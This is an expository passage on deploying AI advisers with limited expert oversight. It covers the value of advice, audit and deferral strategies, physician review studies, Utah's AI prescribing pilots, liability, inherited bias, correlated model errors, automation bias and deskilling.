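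Expectations should probably be modest until these trials publish results. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* notes that earlier digital services for small farmers generally had modest effects. Heavy use is little evidence that a service gives good farming advice. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that an Indian government chatbot has resolved more than 8.2 million queries from farmers, but these were about subsidy payments, and such questions, unlike those about a failing crop, can usually be answered from existing records.

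The World Bank also lists diagnosing crop diseases from photographs among the strengths of such systems. As in the Thai eye screening, the model works directly from an image. But a leaf can turn yellow because of a virus, a lack of nitrogen or too much water, and only the virus calls for pulling up the plant. A fair test would have the model and local extension officers diagnose the same plants in the field, then check both against laboratory results. It should include plants with problems that were not in the model's training data, since farmers will photograph those too.

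Farmers also have a hard time judging for themselves whether advice is good. Suppose weather makes a farm's yield vary by about 30% from year to year, and a farmer follows advice from an app that lowers her yield by 10%. There is still about a 40% chance that her next harvest will be better than her last one, and she may well credit the app for the improvement.

### When weak users gain

It seems odd that weak tutors and support agents gained from advice while weak business owners lost. A little algebra helps. The average value of a suggestion to the person who receives it is

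V = p·a·G − (1 − p)·b·L − c

Here *p* is the share of suggestions that would help, *a* is the chance that the user follows a helpful suggestion, and *b* is the chance that she follows a harmful one. *G* is the gain from following a helpful suggestion, *L* is the loss from following a harmful one, and *c* is the effort it takes her to read and consider a suggestion.

Suppose *G* and *L* are both 10, ignoring *c*. If half of the suggestions would help, a user who follows 70% of the helpful ones and 30% of the harmful ones gains 2 per suggestion. A user who follows 40% of the helpful ones and 60% of the harmful ones loses 1. But if 90% of the suggestions would help, even the second user gains 3. So poor judgment about advice matters most when helpful and harmful suggestions are both common.

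Tutor CoPilot's suggestions deal with one narrow task and follow strategies that experienced teachers chose, so *p* is probably high. The Kenyan assistant had to advise on any problem in any kind of business, with little knowledge of local conditions, so *p* was probably much lower. The community health workers in Nigeria were in a similar position and also got a mixture of good and bad suggestions.

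Local knowledge mostly affects *p*. The tutors' complaint about grade level is a mild example, because a tutor who knows the child can shorten a sentence in a few seconds. Advice that a farming app gives without information about the soil is much harder to correct.

*L* depends on how soon someone notices a mistake. If a hint confuses a child, the tutor can see the confusion in the next message and try another hint. A support agent may hear from an annoyed customer within minutes. A shop owner might follow a bad pricing plan for months before she realizes the plan is at fault, and a farmer who plants the wrong variety has lost the season.

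*G* was probably close to zero for the best agents at Alibaba, because they would have thought of most of the suggestions anyway, but the suggestions still divided their attention (*c*). The obvious remedy is to show these agents suggestions only when they ask.

An adviser's designers can also reduce *L*. A farming app could recommend trying a new fertiliser on one strip of a field and leaving the strip beside it unchanged. If the advice is bad, the farmer loses only part of one strip's crop. Because both strips get the same rain, she can tell at harvest whether the fertiliser made a difference.

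## Dividing cases between the model and the few experts

A nurse or shop owner who can't tell good advice from bad needs somebody to check it, but if experts had time to check every answer, there would be little need for the model. An organisation must therefore choose which cases its few experts see. The experts can approve every answer before it goes out, review only the answers with the lowest model confidence, audit a random sample, or take over the cases the model declines. Passing declined cases to a person is called deferral.

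Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong. The experts have time to review 100 cases, and they correct 90% of the errors they see. If they review the model's 100 least certain answers and 30 of those are wrong, they correct 27, leaving 33 errors. If they review 100 answers chosen at random, they see about six errors, and about 55 remain after their corrections.

These figures assume that experts never change a right answer to a wrong one. The last column of the table shows the results if they do so for 5% of the right answers they review.

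| What experts review | Answers reviewed | Average errors left | Average errors left if experts spoil 5% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 answers at random | 100 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| The 100 least certain answers | 100 | 33 | 36.5 |
| Every answer | 1,000 | 6 | 53 |

When experts make mistakes of their own, having them approve every answer gives worse results than having them read only the 100 doubtful ones. They correct 54 errors but add 47, and the review takes ten times as much work.

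If the model declines the 100 doubtful cases instead, the experts decide them without seeing its answers. Their errors then replace the 30 that the model would have made. If the experts get 10 of the 100 wrong, 40 errors remain in total. If they get 30 wrong, deferring to them has not reduced the total. This can happen because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for experts too.

Whether a case goes to an expert should depend on both the chance of an error and the harm it would cause. An answer about an acne cream with a 30% chance of being wrong can probably go out unreviewed, while an answer with a 2% chance of missing meningitis should go to an expert. A simple way to rank cases is to multiply the two.

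### Errors that the model is sure about

In the example, 30 errors are among the 900 answers the model was more confident about, so reviewing only the doubtful answers will not find them. If a new drug comes out and the model confidently recommends the old one, the number of such errors could triple with no increase in the number of flagged answers.

A small random audit of the unflagged answers can detect this. Suppose the experts use ten of their 100 reviews in each batch of 1,000 cases for the audit. After ten batches, they will have checked 100 unflagged answers and found about three errors if the error rate hasn't changed, or about ten if it has tripled. If they investigate whenever they find seven or more errors, they will have a false alarm about one time in 20 and detect the tripling almost nine times in ten.

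The audit corrects very few errors, so it is useful almost entirely as a measurement. Auditors should answer each case before they see the model's answer, because people tend to accept a wrong answer that is already in front of them. Some audited cases also need to be checked against an outcome or a stronger test, because if the model learned an error that experts share, it will probably be confident about it, and an auditor with the same training will agree.

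### Calibration

To check a model's calibration, a team groups its past answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. If the model was 95% confident in 400 answers and only 340 were right, it should have been 85% confident. The team can then treat the model's "95%" as 85%.

This correction doesn't change which answers are the least certain, so it won't improve the choice of cases to review. That choice depends on the model being less confident in the answers it gets wrong, and even a perfectly calibrated model can fail to do this. If the model were 94% confident in each of the 1,000 answers in the example, its confidence would match its accuracy exactly, but reviewers couldn't use it to choose which 100 answers to read.

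Calibration helps in deciding how many cases to review. If the model's average confidence in the 900 unflagged answers is 98%, they should contain about 18 errors. If an audit suggests there are 30, the model is overconfident on those cases, and the experts should either review more cases or accept more errors than they planned for. The audits have to continue after launch because calibration can fail when the patients change.

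### Learning when to defer

A model's uncertainty is a reason to defer to an expert only if the expert would do better. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that learns from records when that is the case. It works with an existing diagnostic model without changing it. Each training record contains the model's confidence score for an image, the clinicians' verdict, and the correct diagnosis according to a biopsy for breast cancer or a laboratory test for tuberculosis.

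The rule compares what a clinician would gain and lose at each score. Let *z* be the score, and let λ be the weight on sensitivity (the share of ill people detected) as opposed to specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). Where the model would call a patient healthy, the best policy is to defer if

λ·P(z, clinician says ill | ill) > (1 − λ)·P(z, clinician says ill | healthy)

The left side represents the illnesses the clinician would catch and the model would miss, and the right side represents the false alarms she would add. Where the model would call the patient ill, the rule compares the false alarms she would cancel with the illnesses she would miss.

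The records contain few ill people. The part of the British data that trained the rule had 12,169 cases, of which 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, many different cut-offs work equally well on the records but may not work equally well on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the records, so that each one also counts a little towards nearby scores.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers look at every mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

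| Who decides | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to those readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Deferring to the usual readers cut the clinicians' workload by 66%, so the same readers could cover about three times as many women. Deferring to a single reader required only 15% of one reader's usual workload. This version makes a different trade-off from the two-reader system, though Dvijotham and colleagues call it more accurate. By these figures, it would miss about one more cancer in every 2,000 women and wrongly recall about eight fewer women.

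The method improved results for only three of five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have significantly improved the other two. A promising American result comes from a test set with only about 30 cancers.

CoDoC also requires data on how each case turned out. If the clinician's own verdict were used as the correct answer, she would appear to be right every time, and the rule would be fitted as if deferring to her could never do harm. Once the rule is in use, experts would see only the cases it defers if there were no random audit, and nobody would learn how well they do on the others.

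All these results come from replaying old cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. A simpler division of work has been tried with current patients. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that radiologists read only the mammograms that the software did not rate as low risk, a third of the total. They detected 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. Any cancers in the unread two thirds would be found only later, which is another reason to read a small random sample of those mammograms.

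### Physicians who review an AI's consultations

An expert can also review all medical advice, with the model doing the preparatory work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a Google system that questions a patient by text chat without offering a diagnosis or treatment. A second model screens each message for medical advice before the patient sees it. After the chat, the system writes a case note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

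Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the system under the same restrictions. The system asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, while the two human groups asked about 40% and 52%. After review, the system's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, according to an automatic grader, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the other group. Vedadi and colleagues say the results probably understate clinicians' abilities, because clinicians don't normally work this way.

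The reviewing physicians' edits improved the system's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When they edited the early-career physicians' notes, they improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios. This fits the arithmetic of the first table, since a better draft has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that an edit could make wrong. The reviewers also made other edits, such as adding advice about when a patient needs more urgent care.

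Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation took physicians in an earlier study. That would let a physician handle about 1.7 times as many patients, a much smaller gain than leaving some cases entirely to a model would bring.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system in a real clinic, with far closer supervision. In Boston, 100 patients chatted with the system before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The patient's own clinician received the transcript before the appointment.

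No supervisor had to stop a chat, but with 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be up to about 3%. The clinic had also already excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know the source of the treatment plans rated the system's about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

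Live supervision uses more expert time than it saves, so it makes sense only as a step towards lighter supervision. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health. The Boston study used a general model with detailed instructions and no medical fine-tuning, so these results are evidence about supervising a model more than about training one to imitate experts.

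### When a person makes the decision worse

An expert who can correct a model can also overrule it when it is right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The outcome they measured was misconduct, meaning a released defendant missed court or was arrested again.

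A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They had to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, and did so using the roughly random assignment of cases to judges.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

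The judges seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues used judgmental bootstrapping, training another model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed this model, while the weaker judges did worse than it. In the lens model equation, the better judges had a positive *C*, because they were noticing something useful outside the cues. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

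Credentials would not have identified the better judges. They resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. An organisation therefore has to record who overrode the model, why, and what happened next. This takes time, because it needs about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish an expert whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one whose overrides are right half the time.

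An algorithm's output should not always override human judgment. In the Wisconsin trial, following a cruder risk score would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide.

Radiologists have had similar trouble combining a model's judgment with their own. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes an MIT study of a chest X-ray tool that was more accurate than two thirds of the participating radiologists. Seeing the tool's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. (Autor and Manyika say that accuracy declined, but in the passage they quote, the researchers report only that it did not rise.) The radiologists often overrode the tool's confident predictions, and often followed its uncertain ones when their own judgment was better.

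These radiologists did almost the opposite of what a deferral rule would do. When experts combine a model's advice with their own judgment this badly, it may be better for either the model or the expert to decide each case alone. But the tool didn't have the patients' histories, so the radiologists were presumably right to overrule it in some cases.

### What the law lets a model do alone

Utah has gone unusually far in letting a model act without prior approval. The Utah Office of AI Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to try an AI product. In January 2026 it made an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment or handling controlled substances.

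Several other companies have similar agreements. Legion also renews prescriptions, and has to pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Nolla Health went further in September 2026 with first prescriptions for acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), its software can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Two more pilots, August AI's for prescription refills and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October 2026. The Doctronic, Legion and Nolla Health pilots all move from full review to sampling:

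| Pilot | A physician approves first | A physician reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Random sample |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily | Weekly sample |

Healthesystems says the contract requires a review of every decision in Doctronic's second phase, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10%. Reviewing a decision afterwards protects patients less than approving it beforehand, because the patient may already have taken the drug, a risk that is easier to accept with an acne cream than with an antidepressant.

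After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first phase. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician disagreed, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases, but the second review could only raise the approval rate, since nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. Physicians thought the software was overcautious in 31% of the cases where it refused to renew.

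The physicians worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but it can't reveal errors that the software and clinicians share. For Legion, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the software's decisions in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

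In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. That signal gives companies no legal right, and the FDA could still decide to intervene.

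The rules are clearer for software that only advises a professional. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA guidance explains how the agency applies the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. A tool that comments on a clinician's notes could qualify, but one that reads eye photographs or prescribes directly to patients could not.

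Illinois took the opposite approach to Utah in August 2025, when it banned therapy by AI. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions on its own. An organisation there can't move gradually from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample, because a therapist has to remain in charge of every case.

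The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that grade students or assess borrowers. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the organisation using it must give them the training and authority to do so. They don't necessarily have to approve each answer. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as grading and lending, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so anyone deploying such a system needs to check which dates apply.

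### Who is liable

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it harms the patient. When software issues the prescription, it is unclear whether the company behind it has the same responsibility. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not settled this, mostly because nobody has yet brought the question to them. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, which can pay a patient's claim but doesn't determine who was at fault. Utah has had the pilot's terms changed to clarify liability.

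In Google's review system, the physician who approves the message stays accountable for the decision. This is fair only if she has time to review the case properly. If a clinic allows her 30 seconds per case, she is blamed for errors she had little chance of finding. Before launch, the clinic, the software company and the reviewing physicians should agree in writing on how many cases each physician reviews, who is accountable for the cases that nobody reviews, and whose insurance covers them.

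## Recognising the harms of unchecked reliance

An agreement about who pays for a mistake is useful only if somebody notices the mistake. Many of the harms of relying on a model can't be seen in any single case, because each answer looks reasonable. They show up only in counts over many cases, so an operator has to know what to count.

### Errors the model inherits

A model that copies an expert's bad rule extends the harm beyond the people who come to her, because it applies the rule everywhere and without exceptions. A model of the corn judges would have done this with their preference for long ears.

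The best-measured case is an American algorithm that picked patients for extra care. Health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients by expected need. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one such tool's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

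The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. In a simulation that swapped patients until those at the cut-off were equally ill, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The fault lay in the algorithm's target, because the developer had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Race wasn't an input. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less reason to trust it. Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Testing the algorithm only on how well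 it predicted costs would therefore not have revealed the problem.

This algorithm learned from bills, so it isn't strictly an imitative model. But bills record what doctors ordered and for whom, and a model trained to copy past referrals could easily pick up the same pattern.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted:

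| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the cost target with a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the cost target caused most of the problem, but not that anyone became healthier. Counting diagnosed illnesses also has a milder form of the cost target's flaw, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

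Human review did little to correct the bias. Doctors looked at the records of patients with scores in the top 45% and could choose whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest at each score would have given about 27%.

An operator can detect an inherited error by taking people with the same model score and checking whether groups among them differ on something the model wasn't trained to predict. Here, a few laboratory results would have been enough, because Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than other patients with the same score.

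Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) argue in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that such faults are easier to repair in an algorithm than in a person. They cite a study that found Louisiana judges give sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team loses unexpectedly. It's hard to see what anyone could change in the judges to stop this, whereas the manufacturer could change its algorithm's target. But they add that this depends on algorithms being regulated well. Companies have weak incentives to look for such faults, and outsiders rarely get the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

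### The same mistake in every clinic

Suppose that in each of 1,000 clinics, the doctor has a 5% chance of not knowing about a dangerous combination of drugs. About 50 clinics will prescribe it, and a health ministry may notice that those 50 have more poisonings than the rest. If all 1,000 clinics instead rely on one model with a 5% chance of lacking this information, usually none of them will prescribe the combination, but one time in 20 they all will. The expected number of errors is the same, but when all the clinics make the error, the ministry has no unaffected clinics to compare them with.

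The obvious precaution is to ask a second model, and it helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for human panels, that makes nine models worth

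9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but on a second task with definite answers, the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent ones.

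Human second opinions may not be much better. Kohli estimates that small panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on the same kind of material, but these were crowd annotators, and the answer key was based on their own majority vote. The average correlation in Cooke's 40 panels of professional experts was also 0.39, though they were estimating quantities instead of choosing between answers. A colleague from the same department may therefore add no more than a second model would. But a person can add different evidence, for instance by examining the patient.

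Choosing the second model from a different company also does surprisingly little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements. They were interested in false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim. If the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

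FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the same activity, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps explain why. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. Both accept 9.8% of them if ρ is 0.36, and 8.2% if ρ is 0.26. If ρ stays at 0.36 but both error rates drop to 15%, the share that both accept falls to 6.8%. So picking a more accurate checker usually helps more than picking a less similar one. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so greater accuracy tends to come with less independence.

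Consistency checks on two models can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models each claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements. It can't catch the rest, where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

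Lowering the correlation between models is the remedy with the best theoretical support. Kohli calculates that halving it would make nine models equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and mentions mixed panels of people and models as one possible way to do so. Nobody has yet shown that such panels achieve this. Until someone does, cases should remain subject to the random audit even when the models are unanimous.

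### When the world moves on

A model reflects the judgments its experts held when they supplied the data. When doctors later change their first choice of drug, a pest becomes resistant to a spray, or a ministry rewrites the rules for a subsidy, the model still gives its old answers with the same confidence. The simulated security analysts had this problem, and their survey answers hardly changed from year to year.

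Even a model whose knowledge is still correct can become misleading. Suppose a model detects 90% of malaria cases and wrongly flags 10% of other fevers. Where 30% of feverish patients have malaria, 79% of the patients it flags have the disease. If mosquito nets cut that share to 5%, only 32% of flagged patients have it, and a nurse who still treats every flag as malaria will be wrong about most of them.

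The mix of patients can change quickly. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for people on the waiting list for other examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of these other examinations at four centres nearly doubled within about three months. The share of men among patients in the paper's main comparison rose from 38% to 45%.

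Gorbett and colleagues measured how far accuracy can fall on new material, though they did so in a laboratory and tested an error detector instead of an adviser. They trained the detector to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random false claim as more likely to be false than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had learned from but between 0.64 and 0.66 on data sets it had never seen, so it lost at least half of its advantage over guessing.

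Change usually appears first in the incoming cases, which can be counted without an expert. If children under five made up 12% of the cases in the original test and now make up 25%, the test results no longer describe the clinic's patients. A shift in how often the model gives each answer is another warning, as is a rise in unreadable images after a clinic buys a new camera. These signs show only that something has changed, so somebody still has to check a sample of recent answers to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

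If it has, the remedy is to collect fresh judgments from the place where the model is used. The gap between 0.82 and 0.65 gives a rough idea of how much local examples helped Gorbett and colleagues' detector. Dating every expert judgment also helps, because when a guideline changes, the team can find and remove the answers that relied on the old one.

### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong and the user could have known better. Researchers can measure it directly by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could look at recommendations from GPT-4o. One group saw sound recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted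 serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

The physicians who saw only sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but about 70% of the participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

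The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone. The advice in the trial was wrong half the time, which is much worse than the advice most deployed models give. That could exaggerate the harm, since physicians had more errors to follow, or understate it, since physicians who catch one error may start to distrust the rest of the advice.

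A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they saw a numerical rating, averaged from three language models of different families, with a green, amber or red light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

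That is encouraging, but the test was probably too easy for the traffic light. The researchers invented the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models will often make it too, so the light may well be green. The gain is also an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of it came from rejecting bad advice.

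Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, used a model's natural errors instead. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, and varied how the advice looked:

| Form of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points | How often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
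|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with reasons | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the last gain is statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others, while written-out reasoning gives them something to check. But asking for a different format also changed GPT-4's diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of presentation. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. In the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. The ranked list is still a poor default, because doctors made so many errors by following it.

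Another common suggestion is to have everyone, not only auditors, write down their own answer before they see the model's. This protects their independence and gives the operator a record of what they would have done, but it may also make the model's advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A busy nurse with little training may therefore do better seeing the advice first.

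To detect over-reliance, the operator should compare how often people accept advice that later proves right with how often they accept advice that later proves wrong. A high overall acceptance rate is not enough evidence, since people ought to accept good advice. People who accept 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice are doing some checking, but if they accept 93% of the wrong advice, their approval adds almost nothing. Where outcomes are slow to arrive, the operator can get the same information without endangering anyone by planting errors in training exercises.

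### Losing the skill to work without it

A person who relies on a model for long enough may become worse at doing the job alone. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the four Polish centres in the study introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

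In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when it was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Allowing for the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

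They might, but nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the software, and other things changed in those months. The caseload nearly doubled, which could have made the doctors hurry. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which would have helped to show whether they did. The patients who came off the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had started highest, as one would expect if their earlier figures were partly luck.

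On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. A review of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without the software. But the low rate could equally mean that these patients had fewer adenomas than the earlier ones.

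If the software did cause the fall, it may have done so by making the doctors less attentive, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The doctors had spent an average of 27 years in medicine, and three months is a short time to forget what they had learned. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused, and they mention an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was helping.

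Newer evidence suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls Okumura and colleagues' study of similar software "a reassuring signal". Outside endoscopy, the customer support agents and the Nairobi clinical officers both seem to have learned from their software. Whether people learn may depend on what the software leaves them to do. A support agent reads a suggested reply and can reuse it next week, while someone who already knows what polyps look like learns little from a box drawn around one.

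Detecting deskilling requires continuing to measure how people perform without the model. A centre needs about 820 examinations without the software in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, so it can track its doctors as a group but not individually.

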